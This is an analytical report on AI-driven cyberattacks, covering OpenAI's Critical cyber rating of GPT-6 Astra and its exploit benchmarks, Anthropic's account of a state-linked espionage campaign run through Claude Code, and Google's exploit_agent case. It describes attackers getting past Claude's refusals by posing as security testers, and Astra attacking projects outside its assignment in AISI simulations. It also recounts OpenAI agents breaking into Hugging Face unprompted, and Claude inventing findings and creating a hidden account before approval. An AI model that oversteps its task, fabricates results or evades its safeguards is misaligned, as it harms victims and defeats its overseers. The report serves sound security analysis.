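OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, and a model can reach each one by meeting either of two conditions.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
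| First condition | The model automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". | The model, equipped with tools, develops working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. |
| Second condition | The model automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. | The model devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. |
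| Risk | Existing kinds of attack become more common. | A new kind of threat appears, with no ready precedent. |
| Safeguards | OpenAI needs them before release. | OpenAI also needs them during development. |

A hardened system is one whose owners have closed unnecessary ways in and added protections. The definitions give no number for "many" and no test for "hardened", so two people could interpret the same results differently.

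A model can reach High by helping a person. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says High includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. To reach Critical, the model must do the work itself, although a person may still choose the goal.

Neither cybersecurity threshold measures uplift, meaning how much a model improves a particular type of user's results over a stated baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology does, by comparing a novice using the model with a novice using the tools of 2021. A Critical model might add little to an elite team that already finds its own zero-days, while a model well below Critical could greatly help beginners.

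OpenAI starts with automated tests. For some of them, it chooses in advance a score that would indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. Experts can then investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives indicative scores for most of the biology tests but none for the cybersecurity tests, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI set any for cybersecurity or, if it did, how far Astra exceeded them.

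### From "cannot rule out" to release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. The company paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and better protection against model theft. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions Astra might meet.

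OpenAI announced its formal decision on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). It now believed that Astra met the threshold, because the model could discover unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" and turn them into exploits without a person directing each step. This matches the first condition, though "well-protected" is a looser term than "hardened". OpenAI released the model two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days.

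Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It slowed development but did not stop it. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, it paused some training for two weeks and then continued with smaller-scale work. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28, four days before the formal decision. OpenAI says its new safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It has kept the full report behind that judgement internal, partly because the report could help attackers.

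OpenAI planned for malicious users and for the model itself taking harmful action that nobody had authorised. Against malicious users, it combined trained refusals with automated monitoring and restrictions on suspicious accounts. In a test of the refusals alone, with prompts written to get around them, Astra refused 91.5 percent of cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI still found new ways to get help with exploits in its own searches, and then tried to block them. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

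With standard access, Astra completed 2.4 percent of test requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a flaw can be used. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved defenders, it completed 92 percent. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to widen Daybreak Blue access later. An attacker with an ordinary account would therefore get much less from Astra than its test scores suggest, unless the attacker defeated the safeguards or took over an approved account.

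To guard against unauthorised action, OpenAI added monitoring that can pause or end a task. It also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident without its usual safeguards. Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 percent of those tests and Astra in none. But in a separate simulation by AISI, Astra attacked software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so its behaviour on real systems might differ.

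### OpenAI's exploit tests

OpenAI's automated tests cover different parts of an attacker's work. The results below come from the system card and from launch figures collected in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known browser-engine flaws into exploits | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Do the same with 20 newer flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% |
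| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into exploits | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in two browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software, nearly all through zero-days | 4.5% | 45.5% |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the result that attracted the most attention, is weak evidence that it can attack unfamiliar software. The model receives the flawed code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It earns credit for up to 16 levels of control, from reaching the faulty code to running its own code, and OpenAI combines the results of five attempts. OpenAI also warns that Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that instead.

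The newer set contains only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39 percent on it and 100 percent on the original set, but OpenAI appears to count only full control on the newer set, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The newer set gives a better idea of the improvement between models because Astra couldn't score any higher on the original. Astra scored 3.4 times as high as Sol on the newer set, compared with 1.3 times as high on the original. Astra also used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for.

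ExploitGym covers a wider range of software, including the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and gives no credit for partial progress. *ExploitGym* (2026) introduced 898 tasks, of which OpenAI's updated version uses 869. In each task, the model starts with a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. Even so, Astra failed on more than half of the tasks. Known flaws still matter to real attackers, because many organisations patch slowly and criminals have already used exploits developed by AI.

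### The expert-supervised tests

OpenAI's strongest evidence comes from tests on real products. Its experts told Astra to find unknown flaws in two widely used, hardened products, a browser and an operating-system kernel, and to break into them. They monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra ran in Codex, with source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents.

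After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that broke out of the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to that release. It took no more than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system.

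The browser result is impressive partly because Astra succeeded again under realistic conditions after a flawed first success. That first success also shows how easily a test can use a weaker target than intended. But OpenAI doesn't report the number of attempts or the cost. With up to 64 subagents, the 41 hours could represent as many as 2,600 hours of agent work. The experts didn't attempt the same targets by hand, so there is no direct way to tell how much faster or cheaper Astra was. Attackers would also lack source code for many commercial products.

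### Irregular's tests

Irregular evaluated Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. *FrontierCyber* describes the main test, which uses real phones, databases, networks and other systems with no planted flaws. Each challenge has a fixed starting point and a fixed goal, such as reading protected messages, and the model has to find its own route. The system reveals a hidden string when the model reaches the goal. Some challenges use current software, where success usually requires a zero-day, while others use older versions with known flaws, so the number of solved challenges is not a count of zero-days.

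| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite, 7 challenges | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
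| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular says the zero-days Astra found were in widely used software and mobile systems, and it is disclosing them to the affected parties. It also estimated that, at the same price per token, Astra's cost per success was about a third of Sol's, averaged over all its tests.

The difficulty labels are predictions that Irregular makes before any model runs, using features such as the strength of a system's protections and how closely experts have already examined it. Both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are an unreliable guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. The failures on Elite challenges are more informative, but there were only seven of these challenges. If Astra's true success rate on them were 20 percent, it would fail all seven about a fifth of the time.

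### Finding, chaining and hiding

Attackers need to find flaws, combine steps into a complete attack and avoid detection, and models don't improve at these three skills together. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that in late 2025 the leading models were good at single steps but struggled to plan over thousands of actions. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, for example, GPT-5.2-Codex did well on separate security tasks but did not complete a single scenario in CyScenarioBench.

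Irregular builds those scenarios from real incidents. The model has to work through a simulated organisation with several possible routes, and some scenarios include employees it can try to deceive. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the networks also contain monitoring tools that respond to an attacker, which AISI's early ranges lacked. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, and Sol did so in six.

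Because errors compound, small gains in reliability can produce large gains in chaining. Suppose an attack has ten equally difficult steps and a single failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 88 percent of the time will complete 28 percent of attacks (0.88^10). At 95 percent per step, it will complete 60 percent. A modest improvement on single tasks could therefore account for a rise about as large as the one from Sol to Astra. A model may also learn a difficult technique without becoming reliable enough to use it in a long attack. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that an open-weight model had technical skills comparable to some leading models' but completed no scenarios.

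Evasion results hardly changed between the two models. Irregular defines evasion challenges as tasks the model must complete without being detected by monitoring software. Astra solved 20 of the 22 single tasks at least once and had perfect averages in the other two categories, so the two it never solved must have been evasion tasks. With so few tasks, the 52 percent figure is rough, and it does not measure the chance of going unnoticed in a real network.

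Evasion probably lags behind for several reasons. A model gets immediate feedback when an exploit works but none when it sets off a silent alarm, and its trial and error leaves traces. It can study a browser's public source code for as long as necessary, but security companies keep many of their detection methods private and change them often. Developers can also train models more easily on tasks with a clear result, and it's harder to check automatically whether a watchful defender would have noticed an attack.

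FrontierCyber doesn't penalise models for setting off alarms, although Irregular says it could add a penalty later. Some of Astra's 86 successes might have failed against an organisation with a good security team.

### "Hardened" and "fully hardened"

OpenAI's system card rates Astra as Critical, a rating that depends on success against hardened systems. The same card includes Irregular's finding that Astra did not break any fully hardened target.

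The browser tests show how both could be right. In Irregular's test, Astra found a flaw in a browser engine and used it to run code, but the sandbox was switched off, so the exploit alone would not have compromised an ordinary browser. In OpenAI's test, Astra also got through the sandbox of an official release. For that test, Astra had the source code, web access and up to 41 hours. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, and its summary gives no time limits. Astra can apparently break at least some hardened systems under favourable conditions, but it did not break the best-protected ones in Irregular's tests.

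The case for Critical is weakest on the word "many", because OpenAI describes two successful attacks on hardened products, both supervised by experts. Astra also broke ten of the targets in Sandbox Bench, but OpenAI says it doesn't rely on that software as a main line of defence. AISI later found that Astra took over the Zero Energy network in every completed run, which supports the claim that it meets the second condition, though no security team was defending the network.

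There is a good argument for applying the Critical label before the evidence is complete. A dangerous model wrongly rated High may be released with inadequate protection, which is worse than the delay and frustration to legitimate users caused by a wrong Critical rating. OpenAI also treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. By this reasoning, OpenAI's August statement that it could not rule out Critical was enough to justify strict safeguards. The published evidence gives less support to the stronger September claim that Astra meets the threshold.

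OpenAI had interests both for and against the rating, which brought delays and restrictions but also advertised the model's power. Irregular got the access it needed by cooperating with OpenAI, but it did not simply endorse the company's rating, as its finding about fully hardened targets shows. CyScenarioBench is private, which keeps its scenarios out of training data but also prevents other researchers from repeating the test. OpenAI could make its rating easier to judge by publishing how many hardened products Astra attacked and how many of those attacks failed.

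## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Attackers were using a much weaker model against real organisations a year before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its agent for writing software. It investigated for ten days, banned the accounts it identified, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. On November 13 it published its findings in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributing the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

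Almost everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which has published only part of what it found. The company could see what Claude did, which victims and outside investigators usually can't, but not what the operators did outside Claude.

### A framework around a coding agent

The operators built their own harness around Claude Code. Claude broke each attack into small tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing passwords or extracting data, and passed them to subagents. MCP servers connected the agents to a browser, code-analysis software and dedicated penetration-testing computers. The attack tools were mostly free and well known, such as network scanners and password crackers, and the group's own code mainly connected them. To get around Claude's training against harmful requests, the operators presented the work as legitimate security testing.

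Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people did the hardest part, building the framework. Once it existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

Anthropic's account doesn't make clear how much of the coordination Claude did. It describes Claude as the orchestrator, but also as an "execution engine" inside a larger system that tracked the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. If ordinary code did that, the campaign was closer to a fixed workflow than to an agent choosing its own steps. As with Incalmo, some of the success may then be due to the people who wrote the software around the model.

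### The six phases

Anthropic divides the operation into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and started the framework |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and looked for weak points | Reviewed the results before testing began |
| 3. Finding and testing flaws | Researched flaws, wrote exploits and tested them | Approved the break-in |
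| 4. Credentials and lateral movement | Collected logins, worked out where each one was valid, and mapped the internal network | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Documentation | Recorded the systems, logins and data it had found | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

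Anthropic gives approximate times for two examples. In one from the third phase, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, a theft from a database, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. Claude created a hidden account for later access before the operator approved which data to take, so the approvals did not cover every important action.

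In a shorter post about the campaign, Anthropic estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Klein described operators giving brief replies such as "Yes, continue" and "Are you sure about that?", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). If each target needed six decisions of ten minutes each, 30 targets would take 30 hours, less than one person's work week. That would be a large gain in scale, although this calculation leaves out any checking between decisions.

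Even brief approvals can set the pace of an attack if it has to wait for them. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic treats these habits as evidence of who the attackers were. They also suggest that the framework depended on its operators, because an agent that could work alone would probably have kept running outside those hours.

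### What had changed since the summer

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access points, assisted during live break-ins and analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

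Anthropic calls the espionage campaign an escalation because people were still "very much in the loop" in the extortion case. But in August, Klein had said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" in that case, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Anthropic also gave no percentage for the AI's share of the extortion work, so outsiders can't tell how much more autonomous the espionage campaign was.

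The engineering changed more visibly. The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions and directed it at one victim after another. GTG-1002 built software that ran groups of agents against several targets at once and brought in a person at set points.

The extortion operation, which was less automated, may well have had more victims. But the extortionist attacked whatever organisations turned out to be vulnerable, while the spies chose their targets in advance, so the number of victims is weak evidence of which method worked better.

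### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work of the attack and that people did the rest. It bases the estimate on the pace of activity, the volume of requests and patterns in how the accounts were used. It has not published a list of tasks or explained how it weighed a quick scan against hours spent writing an exploit.

Anthropic has also described the figure in different ways. The shorter post applies it to "the campaign", which would normally include choosing the targets and building the framework. Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December 2025 that it was a share of the human tasks needed for an effective attack, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

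Anthropic's figure doesn't seem to be a share of working time. In the two timed examples, people account for only about 3 to 5 percent of the total time if their shortest times are paired with Claude's shortest and their longest with Claude's longest. Either the operators did a good deal of work outside those examples, or Anthropic measured something other than hours.

Counting requests would overstate the contribution of a model that makes many pointless ones, as models with a plain command line did in the Incalmo experiments. There is no evidence that Claude was this wasteful in the campaign, but the published figure doesn't rule it out.

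However it was calculated, the figure measures the AI's share of the work, not the campaign's success rate. An AI could do 90 percent of the work in a campaign that fails against every target. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* reports that four organisations were breached, which would be 13 percent of the 30 targets. The rate might have been higher if Anthropic had not interrupted the campaign.

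The figure also doesn't measure uplift, which requires a comparison with what the attackers would have achieved without AI. Suppose a team can breach four organisations a month by hand. If AI takes over 90 percent of the work and the team still breaches four a month at the same cost, the uplift is zero. An AI that does only 5 percent of the work could provide much more uplift if it finds a flaw the team would never have found.

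Klein came closer to estimating uplift when he told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. If AI does 90 percent of the work and takes up no human time, the labour needed falls tenfold (1/(1 − 0.9)); at 80 percent, it falls fivefold. Klein's estimate is therefore consistent with the published percentage, but both come from Anthropic, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

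The labour saving also shrinks when it includes the work of building the framework. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an attack takes 100 hours by hand and ten with a framework that took 1,000 hours to build. Thirty attacks would take 3,000 hours by hand and 1,300 with the framework, a 2.3-fold reduction rather than a tenfold one. The group would break even after about 11 targets and save more with each additional one, so a framework like this is worth more to an attacker with many targets than to one with a single target.

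VentureBeat also attributes to Anthropic's report a baseline of "10-15 skilled operators" and months of preparation. The published report contains neither.

Anthropic's strongest evidence of automation is speed. At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no person could do by hand. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) Conventional automation can be even faster, so the rate doesn't show that Claude outperformed it.

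### False findings and the need for checking

Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Anthropic reports that Claude claimed to have logins that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. Software can check a claimed login by trying it, so a good harness could discard a false one without human help, although failed logins may alert the victim. Judging whether a document is secret or already public takes wider knowledge. The hardest error to catch is a missed opportunity, because nobody is likely to recheck a server the model has wrongly dismissed.

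False findings are especially harmful in a long attack, because one agent can build on another's mistake. The approvals between phases gave the operators a chance to catch such mistakes, but Claude catalogued hundreds of services, and nobody could verify them all in a ten-minute review. The operators may have checked only the results that the next step depended on, or they may have done more work than Anthropic's examples suggest. CyberScoop takes the second view, describing human review as constant.

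Later attackers automated some of the checking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose software retested whether the agents' findings gave working access before adding them to a report. A Chinese-speaking group told its agents to require evidence when they looked for flaws. Attackers could therefore reduce fabricated results by changing the software around the model, without needing a better model. Google later reported an attack that went ahead without human direction.

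### The dispute over the evidence

Security companies' reports on attacks usually list indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, so that other defenders can look for the same attacker. Anthropic published none, and it didn't name the victims or the attack tools. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and that the attacker used off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect.

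Anthropic could in principle have published more. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* points to a report that the security company Volexity published a month earlier about another suspected Chinese group that used language models. Volexity included indicators and explained why it thought the group was using AI.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done. This is the most serious problem for any claim that AI gave the attackers an advantage. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said existing frameworks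 and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. She saw the operation as a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that AI is powerful and that its own monitoring works. Meta also had a commercial interest, since it released open-weight models.

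The choice of Claude also puzzled people, because a state-backed group could have run a model on its own computers, where no American company could watch it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the attackers wanted to be noticed. Or they may have found Claude Code better than the alternatives and accepted the risk of losing their accounts. In either case, using Claude meant that its developer, Anthropic, could observe them even when their victims could not.

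Klein said that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He based the attribution to China on links to the infrastructure and behaviour of known state-sponsored groups and on targets that suited the Chinese Ministry of State Security, but said he couldn't disclose all the evidence. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

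Publishing the indicators would have helped confirm the intrusions, but not the AI's share of the work. Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace told SecureWorld that malicious code behaves the same in a victim's network whether a person or an AI wrote it. Investigators would need Anthropic's records of the sessions to find out whether the AI or a person chose each step. An outside auditor could check the 80 to 90 percent figure against those records without making them public.

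Critics are right that the group used familiar tools, and Anthropic agrees that it relied on them overwhelmingly. But human penetration testers use the same tools, and much of their skill lies in deciding what to run and how to interpret the results. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial and that what was new was the AI orchestrating them largely on its own. The use of familiar tools helps defenders, because existing security products should recognise many of them.

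There is little reason to doubt that the intrusions took place and that Claude did much of the work. Anthropic admitted that attackers had got past its safeguards, and independent tests soon showed that models could carry out long attacks. Claude's exact share of the work is much less certain. Anthropic offers only Klein's estimate of a ten-person team as evidence on whether the group did better than it would have with skilled people and ordinary scripts.

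### How others used the case

Official descriptions were more cautious than Anthropic's. When Republican members of the US House Committee on Homeland Security invited the company to testify, they called the campaign "AI-assisted" and "partially autonomous". MITRE added the campaign to ATT&CK and attributed it to an actor with a "likely China nexus", a weaker claim than Anthropic's "high confidence" in state sponsorship. The entry helps defenders match the attackers' actions to known techniques, but it does not independently confirm those actions, because MITRE relies on Anthropic's report for nearly all of them.

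The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributed the 80 to 90 percent figure to one AI developer, according to ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats*. It still concluded that autonomous attacks "remain limited", according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. By June 2026, some writers treated the matter as closed. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) says the campaign "settled a question that had been theoretical until then". Its only source for the case is Anthropic's report, so the citation can make the claim look better supported but adds no evidence.

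Anthropic later compared the group with other attackers on its service. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a score from 0 to 100, adding points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. GTG-1002 scored 100, against an average of 46.8. The score measures how concerning a case is, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

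GTG-1002 used 30 ATT&CK techniques, more than the median of 16 but about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, so the number of techniques doesn't explain its score. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in score to how the group linked them into a continuous operation. Most of the other attackers used Claude for preparation, especially writing malicious software, and only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement. ATT&CK had no category for an agent choosing its own next step, and Anthropic was discussing possible additions with MITRE.

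In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the approach had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one case, a criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In all the cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

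This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the operations. Microsoft had also independently described one method used by a Russian espionage group in the report, which makes that case easier to check than GTG-1002. Anthropic now defines uplift as how much more harm is caused with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. In the ShinyHunters cases, it reports that the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in as little as three hours, but it gives no times for the same criminals working without AI.

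## Google's exploit_agent case: from patch to attack without a person

In the operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took. On November 16, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report from Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), described a system that could go from a newly released patch to a break-in without anyone approving a step. GTIG calls the system exploit_agent. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, GTIG's analysts believe it carried out the first cyberattack run from end to end by AI.

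### What ran without a person

The system automatically detected that a software maker had released a patch, inferred which flaw the patch fixed, produced an exploit for that flaw, and used the exploit on websites.

Criminals had long automated the last step, using scripts that try a known exploit on every website they can reach. But someone with specialist skills normally had to work out the flaw and write the exploit first. If AI gave these attackers an advantage over ordinary automation, it was probably in those two steps.

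"End to end" is a generous description because the language-model automation Google described goes only as far as initial access. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that this was the first case GTIG had identified in which an attacker used language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain unauthorised access. The attackers also had scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and installing webshells, small programs that give an intruder remote control of a web server. Ordinary automation or a person may have handled everything after the break-in. People also built the system and presumably decided what to do with the stolen data.

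Google's claim of a "first" is that criminals have deliberately used AI to attack computers without human direction. Worms attacked computers without human direction decades ago, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 although nobody had told them to. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the operators still approved each break-in.

Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google found exploit_agent on an exposed staging server, a computer where attackers keep their tools and stolen data. Google therefore had the attackers' software and some of what they stole, whereas Anthropic had only its own records of the espionage campaign. The system used several models, some from outside providers and some on the attackers' own machines, so no single AI developer could have observed the whole operation.

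Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system successfully attacked. Without that number and the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate or a cost per success. The stolen data alone does not prove that the AI-written exploits worked, because the password-guessing scripts on the same server could also have obtained it. Vanderlee's wording implies that at least some break-ins succeeded. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more careful and told Information Age that the system was set up to reach "an attempted break-in".

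### Who ran it, and against whom

Google has not named a group or a country. The evidence for a Russian-speaking attacker is the Russian comments in the code. One of them, which Google translated and Riley quotes, is an instruction for whoever sets up the system to enter the access keys for the AI models "right here, not in the chat".

The Russian comments are weak evidence of who was behind the attacks. Criminals buy, copy and steal each other's tools, so the attacker may not have written the comments, and anyone can add a few lines of Russian to mislead investigators. The comments also mention a chat, which suggests that an AI assistant may have written the file and was warning its user not to paste secret keys into the conversation. If so, the user probably spoke Russian, since assistants usually answer in the language of the request. Information Age says only that a Russian speaker may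 have developed the framework, operated it, or both, and the comments support little more than that.

Data on the server suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. The operator may have chosen France, or French sites may have happened to use the software the system had exploits for. The operator may also have kept data on other victims elsewhere.

One of the scripts removed webshells that rival attackers had installed, so the operator was probably attacking sites that other criminals could also break into. Those rivals might have used AI too, but mass attacks on badly maintained websites were common long before AI. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told Matthews that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

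### The interval between patch and installation

A patch protects the people who install it, but its release puts everyone else at greater risk because anyone can study the change and work out what was wrong. Before then, perhaps only the vendor knows about the flaw. Specialists call a flaw that has been made public this way an n-day, where n is the number of days since its disclosure. Many companies take weeks to install a patch because they have to test it first, can't restart an important server during working hours, or have forgotten that they use the software.

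The danger depends on how soon a working exploit appears and how quickly companies patch. Suppose companies install a patch at a steady rate over T days and an exploit appears E days after the patch's release. The average company is then exposed for (T − E)²/(2T) days. If T is 30 and E is 10, the average exposure is 6.7 days, and two-thirds of companies are still unpatched when the exploit appears. If automation cuts E to one day, the average rises to 14 days, and 97 percent are unpatched. If defenders then finish patching in 10 days instead of 30, the average falls to about four days, less than the 6.7 days before the attackers sped up.

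Long before language models, experts could turn a patch into an exploit within a day. Security workers joked about "Patch Tuesday, exploit Wednesday", after the day on which Microsoft releases its updates. But experts' time was worth spending only on flaws in important software. An agent that costs a few dollars per attempt can make minor flaws worth exploiting too, and it can start work as soon as a patch appears. According to Riley, GTIG thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use models on n-days than to hunt for zero-days, because n-days give them a limited amount of material to study.

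The best-documented example of this speed involves PaperCut, a maker of print-management software. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two zero-day flaws in its software. After the flaws were disclosed, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, the security company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations, whose attackers had probably used language models to build their exploits. In one network, the attackers went from initial access to control of the whole Windows domain within minutes.

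An organisation that fixed the flaws within three days would have escaped that campaign, but not the attackers who had the exploit before disclosure. The case shows that AI-assisted attackers can strike before many companies have patched. How much time AI saved is unknown, because nobody reported how long a specialist would have taken to produce the same exploits by hand.

The mean time-to-exploit that security companies often quote is of limited use here because it combines zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch is released, with n-days, which they exploit afterwards. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, cites a mean of minus seven days, meaning that on average exploitation began a week before the patch. The mean would be minus seven if attackers exploited half of the flaws 20 days before the patch and half six days after it. It would fall further if zero-days became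 more common, even if nobody got faster at turning patches into exploits. To measure what exploit_agent automates, researchers need the time from patch to first working exploit for n-days alone.

### Speed instead of stealth

Google says that autonomous frameworks give up stealth for speed. They leave a lot of evidence, which makes them easier to detect, and some of their exploits fail. This fits the results of tests in which GPT-6 Astra improved greatly at exploitation but hardly at all at evasion.

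A noisy attack may suit a criminal with thousands of possible victims, because detection may lead to nothing worse than a blocked address or the loss of a rented server. A spy who needs to stay inside one ministry's network for a year has far more to lose. A noisy attack can still succeed if it is quick enough, because a security team that reads its logs the next morning will be too late to stop a theft that took ten minutes.

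The operator of exploit_agent also left the server open, which allowed Google to find it. More careful attackers may have gone unnoticed, so the known cases probably make autonomous attacks look easier to detect than they are. Google expects later tools to be harder to detect and to need less human involvement.

### How Google's account changed during 2026

The November claim is more believable because Google's earlier reports were fairly restrained. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 described productivity gains in reconnaissance, malware development and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). In April, Sandra Joyce, who leads Google Threat Intelligence, said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widespread, according to *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

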